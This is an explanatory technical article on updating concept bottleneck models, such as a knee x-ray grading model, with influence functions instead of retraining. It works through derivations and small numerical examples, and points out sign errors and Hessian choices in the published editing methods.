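# Editing concept bottleneck models with influence functions, and when an edit can replace retraining

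## Concept bottleneck models, influence functions and the retrained model as the standard

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that predicts in two steps. It first predicts a fixed set of concepts, named in advance by people, from an input such as an image. It then predicts a label from those concepts alone, so users can see which concepts a prediction was based on. An influence function, an older tool from statistics, estimates how a trained model's parameters would change if some of the training data were given more or less weight.

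Influence functions offer a way to edit a concept bottleneck model (CBM) without retraining it. When an annotation turns out to be wrong or a patient withdraws a record, the developer can use them to compute a correction to the model's parameters. The correction is an estimate, so its usefulness depends on how close the edited model comes to the one that retraining would have produced.

### A model that reads knee x-rays

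Researchers built concept-based models for recognising faces and animals around 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design with deep networks. Its medical example was osteoarthritis of the knee, using 36,369 x-rays from a study called the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI). For each x-ray, radiologists recorded a severity grade from 0 to 3 and scored ten clinical features, such as bone spurs, calcification and narrowing of the joint space. The ten features are the concepts and the grade is the label.

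In the knee model, the concept predictor g is a ResNet-18, a standard image network, which turns an x-ray x into ten concept scores. The label predictor f then turns those scores into a grade. The full prediction is f(g(x)), so information from the x-ray reaches the grade only through the concepts. When f is linear, the grade is a weighted sum of the scores, and a doctor can see from the weight on bone spurs exactly how much a spur adds to the grade. Koh and colleagues used a linear f for their other task, naming bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour, but a small three-layer network for the knees. The work on editing concentrates on linear f, which makes the mathematics easier.

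Training needs a concept label for every concept on every example, that is, an annotation saying whether (or how strongly) the concept holds. Take a concept that is either present, c = 1, or absent, c = 0, and let p be the probability that g gives to its presence. The usual loss is the cross-entropy

−[c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p)]

which is small when p is close to c. The concept loss is the sum of this quantity over all examples and all concepts, and g is the network that minimises it. (For graded concepts, like those in the knee data, Koh and colleagues used squared error instead.) Once g is fixed, its outputs on the training images become the inputs for f, and f minimises the error in the final label.

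Training the two parts one after the other is called sequential training, and the editing methods assume it. Koh and colleagues also tried fitting f to the true concept labels, and fitting both parts at once. In sequential training, f learns from g's outputs, including its mistakes. Any change to g therefore changes f's training data, so an edit has to update both parts.

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee data, where the sequential model had a root mean square error of 0.418 of a grade, compared with 0.441 for a similar network without concept training. On the bird data, the sequential model was less accurate, getting the species wrong 24.3% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the network without concept training.

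### Correcting one prediction, or changing the model

Suppose g mistakes an artefact on an x-ray for a bone spur, so the predicted grade is too high. A radiologist who spots the mistake can enter the correct score for bone spurs and let f compute the grade again. Koh and colleagues call this a test-time intervention. They simulated it by replacing predicted scores with the recorded ones. Replacing two of the ten scores reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Interventions helped less when f was linear than when it was a three-layer network, a result they could not explain.

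An intervention does not change the model's parameters, so the next x-ray with the same artefact will get the same wrong score. An edit changes the parameters of g and f. If the error arose because annotators marked such artefacts as spurs, correcting their labels and updating the model could help every later patient. The benefit could also be very small, because an edit approximates retraining on the altered data and can repair no more than retraining would. A single corrected label is one of about 364,000 in the knee data.

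*Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (ECBM; Hu, Ren and colleagues, 2024; conference version 2025) gives formulas for three kinds of edit. The smallest edit corrects individual concept labels and leaves the rest of the example unchanged. This suits medicine, where images are expensive and an x-ray with one wrong concept label out of ten still has nine good ones. Wrong concept labels are common enough to matter. Koh and colleagues found the bird attributes so noisy that they replaced them with a majority vote within each species, and *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues) reports that mislabelled concepts can significantly degrade a CBM's performance.

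A larger edit adds or removes a whole concept. Doctors may learn of a new risk factor, or decide that an existing concept is spurious or discriminatory. The remaining kind of edit deletes entire training examples, because someone has poisoned them or a person has asked for erasure under privacy law. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to examples that arrive after training.

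Retraining would handle all of these cases, and Hu and colleagues treat it as the ground truth against which they judge their edits. They object to the time it takes. One retraining took between roughly an hour and a half and six hours on their single RTX 3090 graphics card. That is tolerable once, but it becomes a burden if corrections arrive every day or if g is a much larger network than a ResNet-18.

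### Deriving the influence function

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s to find the data points that most affected a regression's results. Their models were tiny; one 1980 paper used 24 data points and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang (2017) brought the technique to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

Write θ for all the parameters of the model and R(θ) for the training loss, a sum over examples. Let q(θ) be the part of the sum that the edit takes out, which might be the loss on one concept label or on one patient. Now give that part an adjustable extra weight ε, so that the loss becomes

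R(θ) + ε q(θ)

This is the original loss when ε = 0 and the loss without the part q when ε = −1. Let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise the loss for a given ε. Then θ(0), or θ₀, is the trained model, and θ(−1) is the retrained model, which we would like to find without retraining.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, whatever the value of ε:

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇q(θ(ε)) = 0

Since this holds for every ε, we can differentiate it with respect to ε. The chain rule gives

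[∇²R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇²q(θ(ε))] · dθ/dε + ∇q(θ(ε)) = 0

Now set ε = 0. The term with ε in front vanishes, and what remains in the brackets is the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the original loss at θ₀. It measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Solving for the derivative,

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇q(θ₀)

This is the influence function. It gives the rate at which the optimum moves as the weight on q begins to change. Removing q means going from ε = 0 all the way to ε = −1, so we multiply the rate by −1 and add it to where we started:

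edited parameters = θ₀ + H⁻¹ ∇q(θ₀)

The plus sign is there because training pushed the parameters downhill on q, along with everything else in the sum, so removing q moves them back uphill on q, in the direction of its gradient. Correcting a label instead of deleting it means removing the old loss term and adding the new one, which gives θ₀ − H⁻¹[∇q_new(θ₀) − ∇q_old(θ₀)].

Several formulas in the original papers have sign errors. Koh and Liang average the loss over n examples instead of summing it, so for them removal is ε = −1/n; the n cancels and the answer is the same. But their formula for replacing one version of a training point with another has a factor of −1/n where the derivation gives +1/n. The derivation in the appendix of *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* ends by adding the influence function to θ₀ instead of subtracting it, although the main text has the right sign in its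 formula for deleting examples from g. The same paper prints the concept loss with the label inside the logarithm and no minus sign. This must be a misprint, because an absent concept would then require the logarithm of zero. Lin and colleagues repeat it.

### What the formula takes for granted

The derivation assumes that training reached an optimum, where the gradient is zero. Developers often stop training a deep network early, which leaves some gradient. In Koh and Liang's analysis of this case, a full optimisation step from the unfinished model splits approximately into a part that is the same whatever one removes and a part due to the removal, which the influence function estimates. The formula can therefore still isolate the effect of the removal. However, a retrained model usually also includes some of the progress left over from the original training, so a naive comparison mixes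 the two effects.

The Hessian must also be invertible, and the loss must curve upwards in every direction for θ₀ to be a proper minimum. A linear f with cross-entropy loss and a little regularisation meets this condition, but a deep g generally does not. Its loss has flat directions, where there is no curvature to divide by, and may have directions of negative curvature, where the formula moves the parameters the wrong way.

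A ResNet-18 has about eleven million parameters, so its Hessian would have more than a hundred trillion entries, too many to compute in practice. Hu and colleagues compute the Hessian for f, which is small, but use EK-FAC for g, a layer-by-layer approximation that takes less computation.

The size of the change also matters, because the influence function is exact only for an infinitesimal ε, and an edit uses it to go all the way to −1. Koh and Liang acknowledged this limit and wrote that how to estimate the effect of, for example, all of a hospital's patients was an open question. Removing one of the ten knee concepts is not an infinitesimal change, since it removes a tenth of the terms in the concept loss.

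### The mean of three numbers

A model with one parameter, θ, illustrates these limits. The data are the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and the loss on a number z is half the squared error, ½(θ − z)². The gradient of that loss is θ − z and its second derivative is 1. Summed over the three numbers, the gradient is 3θ − 15, which is zero at θ = 5, the mean, and the Hessian is 3.

Now remove the 9. The gradient of its loss at θ = 5 is 5 − 9 = −4, so the influence function gives 5 + (−4)/3, or 3.67. Retraining gives the mean of 2 and 4, which is 3. The estimate moves in the right direction and stops a third of the way short. (With the sign wrong it would have gone to 6.33, *towards* the number we removed.)

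Why does it fall short? The Hessian of 3 still includes the curvature that the 9 contributed. Once the 9 has gone, the curvature is only 2, and dividing by 2 gives 5 + (−4)/2 = 3, exactly right. This is a Newton step. In general it reads

θ₀ + [H − ∇²q(θ₀)]⁻¹ ∇q(θ₀)

and the only difference from the influence function is that it uses the Hessian of the altered loss in place of the original one. It is exact here because the loss is quadratic, so its curvature is the same everywhere. With cross-entropy or a deep network the curvature changes along the way, and the Newton step is an approximation too. It also costs more, since each edit needs a new inverse, while the influence function can reuse one inverse for any number of edits. The literature does not always keep the names apart: in their proof for corrected concept labels, Hu and colleagues describe as a Newton step an update that uses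 the original Hessian.

If we remove m of n numbers, the influence function predicts only a fraction 1 − m/n of the true shift in their mean. If we remove 3% of a large dataset, it predicts 97% of the shift. If we remove both the 4 and the 9 from our three numbers, it predicts a third of the shift and gives a new mean of 4 instead of 2.

I would be cautious about applying the 97% to a CBM, because the effect of a deletion depends on the share of the *relevant* data it removes. If only twenty x-rays show some rare feature, deleting ten of them drastically changes what the model has learned about that feature, even though it barely changes the dataset.

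Damping is the usual remedy when the Hessian has no stable inverse. It adds a positive constant δ to each diagonal entry, which raises the curvature in every direction and makes it positive in all of them if δ is large enough. This amounts to penalising distance from the trained parameters. In the example, damping of 1 changes the Hessian from 3 to 4, and the influence function now gives 5 + (−4)/4 = 4.

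| Method | Result after removing 9 | Distance from the retrained value | Share of the true shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 5 | 2 | none |
| Influence function, damping of 1 | 4 | 1 | half |
| Influence function | 3.67 | 0.67 | two thirds |
| Newton step | 3 | 0 | all |
| Retraining | 3 | 0 | all |

So damping has brought the answer closer to no edit. In a direction where the loss has positive curvature λ, damping multiplies the move by λ/(λ + δ). This factor is three quarters in our example, but with λ = 0.01 and the same δ it would be about one hundredth. Deep networks have many such nearly flat directions, and a heavily damped edit barely changes the parameters along them. The effect of a given δ also depends on the scale of the loss. Koh and Liang used damping of 0.01 for a convolutional network, which corresponds to 0.01n if the loss is summed over n examples instead of averaged.

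### Which retrained model?

Fidelity is how closely an edited model matches the retrained model, in parameters or in predictions. In the three-number example, it was a single distance. In a CBM, we can measure it in the weights of f, the weights of g, the predicted concepts and the final labels.

Two models can have the same test accuracy and still make different predictions. Suppose the edited and retrained models each grade 90 of 100 x-rays correctly. If they fail on different patients, they disagree on 20 of the 100. Closeness to the retrained model should also be compared with how close the original model already was. If one correction among thousands barely changes the model when it is retrained, an edit that does nothing will look excellent. The table therefore includes a row for no edit, which is most important when judging a strongly damped method.

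The harder problem is that a deep network has no single retrained model. Training starts from random or partly random weights and processes the data in random order, and the loss is non-convex, with many low points that training might reach. Two runs on identical data finish with different parameters and somewhat different predictions. Each retraining run therefore draws one model from a distribution of possible models.

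Koh and colleagues report how much their results varied with the random seed alone. For the sequential bird model, two standard deviations were 0.6 percentage points around the 24.3% error. For the knee model in which f learned from the true concept labels, they were 0.024 around a typical error of 0.435. Hu and colleagues also give a spread for their retrained models. On the knee data, after changes to concept labels, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) was 0.8825 ± 0.0054. But each of their ten repetitions altered a different random set of labels, so that spread reflects both randomness in training and the choice of edit.

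These are all spreads in overall scores, and the models themselves can differ much more than their scores do. Differences in parameters can be especially misleading, because swapping two hidden units of a network, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but none of the predictions. Distance in parameters is therefore a poor measure for a g retrained from scratch, and it is better to compare predictions. It is a fair measure for a linear f fitted to fixed concept scores, because the optimum is unique.

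Retraining from the trained weights instead of from scratch can make the retrained model less random. Koh and Liang did this with their convolutional network, removing a training point and continuing from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps. This is a reasonable test of the influence function, which is a local estimate around θ₀. But it does not show where a fresh run would have ended up, and the fresh run is the natural standard for someone who wants to remove the effect of a poisoned example.

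A fair comparison with retraining from scratch therefore needs several retrained models. We can then compare how far the edited and unedited models are from the retrained models with how far the retrained models are from each other. If the edited model is no further from the retrained models than they are from each other, it can't be distinguished from them on that measure. If the same is true of the unedited model, the edit was too small for the test to detect.

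## Correcting wrong concept labels

If annotators marked an artefact as a bone spur on some of the training x-rays, correcting those labels slightly changes how g scores every x-ray, even those that were labelled correctly. Hu and colleagues therefore edit the two parts in the order they were trained, first estimating the new g and then using its concept scores to estimate the new f.

### Editing the concept predictor

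The edit to g applies the replacement formula derived above to every corrected label:

edited g = g − H_g⁻¹ Σ [∇L(corrected label) − ∇L(wrong label)]

Here L is the loss on one concept of one x-ray, H_g is the Hessian of the original concept loss, and the sum covers only the corrected labels.

The difference in brackets is simpler than it looks. Let s be the raw score that g computes for a concept before converting it into a probability p. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to s is p − c, where c is the concept label. If c is the wrong label and c′ the corrected one, p cancels:

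(p − c′) − (p − c) = c − c′

Changing an x-ray's concept label from 1 to 0 contributes exactly ∇s, the gradient of the raw score, however confident the model was. The edit moves the parameters to lower the score on that x-ray, and H_g⁻¹ limits movement in directions that would disturb predictions on other x-rays.

The label doesn't affect the curvature with respect to s either, since the second derivative is p(1 − p). This makes correcting a label easier than deleting an example. When we removed the 9 from the three numbers, the influence function underestimated the change because the Hessian still included the 9's curvature. A corrected example stays in the loss and, if s is linear in the parameters, contributes the same curvature under either label, so the influence function and the Newton step are the same. In a deep network, the Hessian also has the term (p − c)∇²s, which changes with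 the label.

### Approximating the Hessian with EK-FAC

Computing H_g⁻¹ takes the most computation, and Hu and colleagues offer two versions of the edit that do it differently. CBM-IF uses the Hessian directly. ECBM, which is also their name for the whole method, uses eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC).

EK-FAC starts by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix. This matrix keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but treats the network as linear, as *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) explains. In the notation above, it keeps p(1 − p) and drops the term with ∇²s. It has no directions of negative curvature, which removes one of the problems with deep networks. For the cross-entropy loss, *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that it equals the Fisher information matrix, which is the average of ∇L∇Lᵀ with labels drawn at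 random from the model's predicted probabilities.

Hu and colleagues use the name Fisher information for a slightly different matrix, computed from the recorded labels instead of random ones. The two can differ greatly. If p = 0.99 and the recorded label is 1, the squared derivative is 0.01² = 0.0001, while p(1 − p) is 0.0099. They agree on average if one in a hundred such labels is 0. But when a network has fitted nearly all its training labels, including the wrong ones, the squared derivative is on average smaller than p(1 − p). The estimated curvature is then too low and the edit too large, unless damping compensates.

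The Gauss–Newton matrix is as big as the Hessian, so EK-FAC next treats the layers as independent. It sets the curvature between weights in different layers to zero, which leaves one block per layer. In a network with ReLU activations, such as a ResNet-18, the blocks of the Gauss–Newton matrix are the same as those of the true Hessian, according to *Better Hessians Matter*. Separating the layers therefore loses the cross-layer curvature, but within each layer the Gauss–Newton matrix loses nothing. (This does not hold for the version with recorded labels.)

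If an edit ignores the cross-layer curvature, the layers can all correct the same error. Suppose a network has two layers of one weight each, both equal to 1, and its output is the product of the weights. The label then changes from 1 to 1.1, with squared error as the loss. Moving either weight to 1.1 would fix the output if the other stayed at 1. An edit that treats the weights as independent moves both to 1.1, so the output becomes 1.21 and changes by about twice as much as it should.

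A single block is still too large. The biggest layers of a ResNet-18 have 2.36 million weights each, so each of their blocks has about 5.6 trillion entries. To shrink them, EK-FAC uses the structure of a layer's gradient. A layer multiplies its input activations by a matrix of weights. The gradient for the weight between input i and output k is aᵢdₖ, where aᵢ is the activation and dₖ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. Each entry of the block is therefore an average of four factors, and if activations and derivatives are statistically independent the average splits in two:

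mean(aᵢ aⱼ dₖ dₗ) ≈ mean(aᵢ aⱼ) × mean(dₖ dₗ)

The block is then the Kronecker product of two small matrices, one of activation covariances and one of gradient covariances (without subtracting the means). A Kronecker product replaces each entry of the first matrix with that entry times the whole second matrix. For the biggest layers, the two matrices have 4,608 and 512 rows, so together they have about 21 million entries, compared with 5.6 trillion in the full block. In a convolutional layer, the activations are those in the image patch under the filter, and the covariances are also averaged over positions in the image.

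Computing the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of both matrices is then practical. Multiplying them in pairs gives the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the whole block, which are 2.36 million perpendicular directions and an estimate of the curvature along each. Up to this point the method is K-FAC, which Martens and Grosse published in 2015.

The "eigenvalue-corrected" part of EK-FAC reduces the error from assuming that activations and derivatives are independent. Suppose a layer has one weight and there are two training examples. The activation and the derivative are both 2 in the first example and both 0 in the second. The weight's gradients are then 4 and 0, so their mean square is 8. K-FAC multiplies the mean squared activation, 2, by the mean squared derivative, also 2, and gets 4. EK-FAC keeps the K-FAC directions but measures the curvature along each from the actual gradients, which gives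 8. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes this as replacing the implied eigenvalues with the exact diagonal of the Gauss–Newton matrix in those directions. The correction takes one more pass over the training data, and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) reports that EK-FAC gives better influence estimates than K-FAC. But the directions still come from the independence assumption, and EK-FAC still treats each layer separately.

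Damping now only requires adding a constant λ to each corrected eigenvalue. To compute the edit, the program rotates the summed gradient into the K-FAC directions, divides each component by its damped eigenvalue and rotates the result back. It never has to build the full block.

Anyone who implements the edit from the paper should check its scale. Hu and colleagues sum the concept loss over n training examples in their formula for g, but average the curvature over n in their EK-FAC algorithm. The inverse of the average is n times the inverse of the sum, so an edit that combines the two as printed would be n times too large, before accounting for damping.

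### Editing the label predictor

Once g has changed, so have the inputs of f. Hu and colleagues' Theorem 4.3 estimates the new f as

edited f = f + H_f⁻¹ Σ [∇L_Y(old scores) − ∇L_Y(new scores)]

where L_Y is the loss on the final label of one example, and both gradients are with respect to the parameters of f. The old scores come from the original g and the new ones from the edited g. This sum runs over *all* the training examples, because editing g changes every score.

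If training took f exactly to its optimum without regularisation, the gradients at the old scores sum to zero and only the second term matters. Otherwise, the first term cancels whatever gradient remained at the end of training, leaving only the effect of the new scores.

H_f is the Hessian of the label loss at the old concept scores. To derive the formula, Hu and colleagues estimate how f would change if the concept scores of one training example were replaced, ignoring the small effect on the Hessian. They then add up these estimates over all the examples. Ignoring the effect on the Hessian is harmless for one x-ray among thousands, but the edit replaces the scores of every x-ray, and the omitted effects add up to the whole difference between the old Hessian and the new one.

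This makes the formula a first-order estimate in the change of the concept scores. It should work well when g barely changes but can fail badly after a large change. Lin and colleagues repeat the formulas for both g and f without modification. Hu and colleagues' own theorem for removing a concept, by contrast, uses the Hessian of f at the new scores.

### A worked example

The following calculation is not in either paper, and its edit is deliberately extreme. It uses three training examples, each with one input, one concept and one numerical target. The third example's concept label is wrong and should be 2.

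| Example | Input | Concept label | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 (should be 2) | 2 |

Let g multiply the input by a concept weight w, and let f multiply the concept score by a label weight v. Neither has an intercept, and both use half the squared error as their loss.

The Hessian for w is the sum of the squared inputs, 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. The products of inputs and concept labels add up to 1 + 4 + 0 = 5, so training gives w = 5/9. The concept scores are then 5/9, 10/9 and 10/9. For v, the Hessian is the sum of the squared scores, 25/9, and the products of scores and targets add up to 5, so training gives v = 5 ÷ (25/9) = 1.8.

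Now correct the label of example C from 0 to 2. The gradient for w is the error times the input. It was (10/9 − 0) × 2 = 20/9 under the wrong label and is (10/9 − 2) × 2 = −16/9 under the corrected one. The difference is −4, so the edit gives

w = 5/9 − (−4)/9 = 1

Retraining also gives 1, because the products of inputs and concept labels now add up to 9. The edit matches retraining exactly because the loss is quadratic and its curvature doesn't depend on the labels.

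The new scores are 1, 2 and 2, the same as the targets, so retraining would give v = 1. What does Theorem 4.3 give? At the old scores the gradient is zero. At the new ones it is 1.8 × 9 − 9 = 7.2. The formula divides this by the old Hessian, 25/9:

v = 1.8 − 7.2 ÷ (25/9) = −0.79

The label weight fell by about 2.6 when it should have fallen by 0.8. The step is in the right direction but 3.24 times too long, which is the ratio of the new curvature, 9, to the old, 25/9. Recomputing the Hessian at the new scores gives the correct weight, 1.8 − 7.2/9 = 1.

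If the wrong label had been 1.9 instead of 0, the edit would have been much smaller. Training would have given w = 0.978 and v = 1.023, and the formula would have changed v to about 0.999. The table compares the two cases, with g already edited to w = 1.

| Method for f | Label weight (wrong label 0) | Label weight (wrong label 1.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave f unchanged | 1.8 | 1.023 |
| Theorem 4.3, old Hessian | −0.79 | 0.999 |
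| Same formula, new Hessian | 1 | 1 |
| Retraining | 1 | 1 |

In the extreme case, the formula does worse than leaving f alone. The fully edited model predicts −0.79, −1.58 and −1.58 for targets of 1, 2 and 2. In this example, the formula moves v further from the retrained value than leaving f unedited would whenever the wrong label is between 0 and about 0.68. For small edits, halving the change in the concept weight cuts the error to about a quarter.

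The formula can also undershoot. Suppose the true label of example C were 0 and the annotator had written 2. Training would give w = 1 and v = 1, and the correction would change w to 5/9. Retraining would raise v to 1.8, but the formula would raise it only to about 1.25, because the old Hessian is larger than the new one here.

Damping could hide the problem. Adding 56/9 (about 6.2) to the old Hessian of f would give exactly v = 1, but only because 56/9 happens to equal the missing curvature. The same damping applied to g would give a concept weight of about 0.82 instead of 1.

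### Refitting the label predictor

A simpler way to update f is to retrain it. Hu and colleagues recommend this in a remark in their appendix, because a single linear layer takes little compute to train and "direct retraining is more practical and accurate". They give this as the reason their error bounds cover only g. However, the algorithms in the same appendix use the approximate formula for f. Hu and colleagues also say there that the Hessian of f is feasible to compute, and they introduce EK-FAC for g, but the ECBM algorithms use EK-FAC for f too.

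I find the argument for refitting f convincing. Theorem 4.3 already requires the edited g's scores for every training example, so the compute-heavy pass through the network is necessary whether or not we refit f. The training data for f is then a table with ten columns for the knees, or 112 for the birds. If f sorts x-rays into four grades, it has 40 weights and four intercepts. For the 200 bird species, it has 22,400 weights. Its Hessian would have about half a billion entries, but a standard optimiser can fit a linear classifier without building the Hessian. Starting from the old f would make the fitting faster still.

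Refitting f also helps when the edit to g is imperfect. If damping of 1 had changed the Hessian for w in the extreme example from 9 to 10, the edited concept weight would be 0.956 instead of 1. With the retrained model's label weight, v = 1, every prediction would be 4.4% too low. Refitting f to the edited g's scores would give v = 1.047, which is further from the retrained value but makes the predictions correct again.

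The final labels are a poor test of whether the edit to g worked, because f can make up for wrong concept scores. In the example, the original model (w = 5/9, v = 1.8) had wrong concept scores but still predicted all three targets perfectly, because 5/9 × 1.8 = 1. A developer who corrects concept labels usually wants better concept predictions, since these are what a doctor reads and can overrule. An evaluation should therefore compare the edited and retrained models' concept predictions as well as their final labels.

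### What a labelling error looks like

In their main experiment on this kind of edit, Hu and colleagues picked 3% of the examples at random and changed one randomly chosen concept label in each. This changed about one concept label in 330 in the knee dataset and one in 3,700 in the bird dataset. Lin and colleagues describe the same experiment as flipping one label.

For the knee x-rays this is the right kind of change, because each x-ray has its own concept labels and one of them can be wrong. But real errors are often systematic. Annotators who mistake an artefact for a bone spur will probably do so each time, and correcting all those labels moves g in a consistent direction, whereas the effects of random flips partly cancel out.

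The bird dataset, CUB, is a worse match. Both papers keep Koh and colleagues' majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crow images show black wings, every crow gets that label. CUB has 11,788 images of 200 species, or about 59 per species. Flipping the label on one crow makes it differ from all the other crows, which no annotator's mistake could do after the vote.

If someone corrected a real annotation on one image of a crow, the majority vote would usually stay the same, and so would every training label. If the correction changed the majority, the label would change on every crow in the training set, which is a much larger edit to what the model has learned about crows. The concept score for a typical crow might go from near 0 to near 1, as in the worked example, where the old Hessian made the formula for f overshoot. In the bird model, the weight that links black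 wings to crows gets most of its curvature from images to which the model assigns an appreciable probability of being crows. If nearly all of these images had concept scores close to 0 before the correction, the old curvature would be tiny, and only damping would keep the step from being far too large.

Hu and colleagues also flipped concept labels in the bird dataset, trained a model on the result, and then used the edit to correct the model. Lin and colleagues specify that the flips affected 10% of the individual concept labels, chosen at random. Like a real correction, this edit replaces wrong labels with right ones, and it involves many more labels. But the errors are still scattered across images, so most crow images keep the correct label for black wings, and g can learn the concept from them even before the edit. Changing one concept for every image of a species, and comparing the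 result with several retrained models, would be a more realistic test for this dataset.

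## Removing a concept from a trained model

Removing a concept changes the number of parameters in the model, unlike correcting a concept label. If doctors decide that the knee model should stop using calcification, retraining produces a g with nine outputs instead of ten and an f with nine inputs. In a ResNet-18, each concept score is a weighted sum of 512 features plus an intercept, so g loses 513 parameters. With four grades, f loses four weights. An influence function estimates how much each parameter changes, so it can't describe the change to a model that lacks some of those parameters.

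### Padding the smaller model with zeros

Hu and colleagues get around this by padding the smaller model to the size of the original. The padded network is the nine-output g that retraining would produce, with a row of zeros inserted in its last layer where the weights for calcification used to be. It has as many parameters as the original, gives the same nine scores as the smaller network, and always gives zero for calcification. Removing the row of zeros from an estimate of the padded network therefore gives an estimate of the smaller one.

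The same device works for f. In a linear f, calcification contributes its score times its weight, so a score of zero contributes nothing, whatever the weight. Hu and colleagues state in Lemma 4.5 that setting a concept's score to zero gives the same predictions as deleting the concept. They can then estimate the f that retraining would produce with calcification's score fixed at zero, then drop the unused weights. The lemma is for a linear f, but the argument also holds for the three-layer network that Koh and colleagues used for the knees, because its first layer takes a weighted sum of the scores.

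A concept is removed only if f receives zero for it. If f takes probabilities instead of raw scores, a row of zeros in g gives a raw score of 0, which becomes a probability of 0.5. The removed concept would then add half its weight to every prediction. In that case, the program should set the concept's input to f to zero directly.

### Editing g when part of the loss is flat

Let R′ be the concept loss summed over the remaining concepts only, and H′ its Hessian. Theorem 4.4 estimates the padded network as

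edited g = g − H′⁻¹ ∇R′(g)

At the end of training, the gradients of all the concepts sum to zero, so the gradients of the remaining concepts sum to minus the gradient of the removed one. The formula is therefore the Newton step from the three-number example, computed with the curvature of the altered loss.

A Newton step is a sensible choice for so large a change. Removing one of the ten knee concepts removes a tenth of the terms in the concept loss, and removing ten of the 112 bird concepts removes 9%. If every knee concept contributed equally to the curvature, an influence function with the original Hessian would make only 90% of the change that retraining would, and the Newton step would make up the rest.

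If training stopped before convergence, the gradient of the loss on the remaining concepts also includes the gradient that the original training had not reduced to zero. The formula then removes the concept and trains the model a little further in the same step. Using the negative gradient of the removed concept's loss instead would isolate the removal.

A more awkward problem is that H′ never has an inverse. The scores for the remaining concepts don't depend on the row for calcification, so R′ is flat in that row's 513 directions. The gradient and curvature are both zero there, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. Damping of δ changes this to zero divided by δ, which is zero. The damped step therefore leaves the row unchanged, even though the padded network should have zeros there.

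Hu and colleagues write that they restrict the row to zero during the edit, but neither of their printed algorithms for removing a concept includes this step. Both algorithms delete the row only at the end, after using the edited g to update f. A program that follows them literally would still pass the old calcification scores to f while computing its update. Setting the row to zero before updating f fixes this, and it can't affect the other scores because they don't use the row.

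If the training loss includes the penalty (δ/2)‖g‖², a weight w in the removed row now has gradient δw and curvature δ, so the Newton step moves it by −w, to exactly zero. Hu and colleagues describe damping the Hessian as essentially equivalent to adding this penalty, but the two have opposite effects in the removed row, because damping holds a parameter near its trained value while the penalty pulls it towards zero.

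The EK-FAC version avoids the flat directions only by using the wrong curvature. Its approximate Hessian sums over all k concepts, including the removed one. This makes the update an influence-function step instead of a Newton step, so the shortfall returns.

### Editing f after the concept has gone

Theorem 4.6 updates f in the same way:

edited f = f − H_f⁻¹ Σ ∇L_Y(new scores)

The new scores come from the edited g, with the removed concept's score set to zero, and the sum runs over all the training examples. Lin and colleagues state the theorem with H_f also computed at the new scores, but the proof in the appendix derives the Hessian at the old scores, and the algorithms use the old scores too.

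This matters a lot when concepts are correlated. Suppose a knee model has two concepts, bone spurs and joint narrowing, and the severity grade is their sum. Both scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Training f with squared error gives each concept a weight of 1. Suppose we then remove bone spurs and the narrowing scores stay the same.

Retraining raises the weight on narrowing from 1 to 1.8. Patients with narrow joints usually have spurs as well, so the larger weight makes up for most of what spurs contributed to the prediction. Applying the theorem means setting the scores for spurs to zero. The average gradient for the weight on narrowing is then 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 and the new curvature is 1, so the weight rises by 0.8 and matches retraining. With the old Hessian, the same gradient gives a rise of 0.8/(1 − 0.8²), or 2.22.

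| Method for f | Weight on narrowing | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the weight on spurs, change nothing else | 1 | 1.00 |
| Theorem 4.6 with the old Hessian | 3.22 | 2.38 |
| Theorem 4.6 as stated | 1.8 | 0.36 |
| Retraining | 1.8 | 0.36 |

The old Hessian makes the step too long by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. At ρ = 0.3 the step is only 10% too long, but at 0.8 the edited f is much worse than one that simply drops the concept. If the program also does not set the scores for spurs to zero, the gradient is zero and f does not change, so the result is the first row of the table. The code behind the published experiments may differ from the printed algorithms, and damping would shorten the step, but anyone who implements the method should still check which scores go into the Hessian.

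Refitting f avoids all of this, and the developer only has to delete one column from its table of training data first.

### Whether the other concepts should move

The example assumed that removing spurs leaves the scores for narrowing unchanged. This would not be true in a ResNet-18 where the concepts share layers. The ten rows of the last layer contain 5,130 parameters, while the layers beneath them contain about eleven million. The labels for all ten concepts train those shared layers together, so the resulting features are a compromise. Without the labels for bone spurs, training might find features that predict narrowing better, or it might lose useful information about which part of the x-ray matters. In both cases, all nine remaining scores change, and Theorem 4.4 has to predict the change in a part of the network where the loss is not convex.

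When each concept has its own predictor on frozen features, removing one concept doesn't change the predictors for the others, so there is no change in them to estimate. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2023) start from a trained network and leave it unchanged. For each concept, they collect 50 pairs of images, one of each pair with the concept and one without, and fit a linear classifier to the network's features. The classifier for stripes is not trained on the examples for snow, so if a developer removes snow, retraining would give exactly the same score for stripes as before, and only f needs an update.

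The difficulty in removing a concept comes from the design of g. A developer who expects the list of concepts to change often could choose frozen features, which make every later removal exact, though the features then never adapt to the concepts. Even with a shared network, leaving g alone, deleting the row and refitting f is an approximation worth trying, since it takes little compute. Hu and colleagues compare their edits with retraining but not with this baseline, so we can't tell from their experiments how much of the result comes from editing the shared layers.

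### Ranking concepts by what their removal costs

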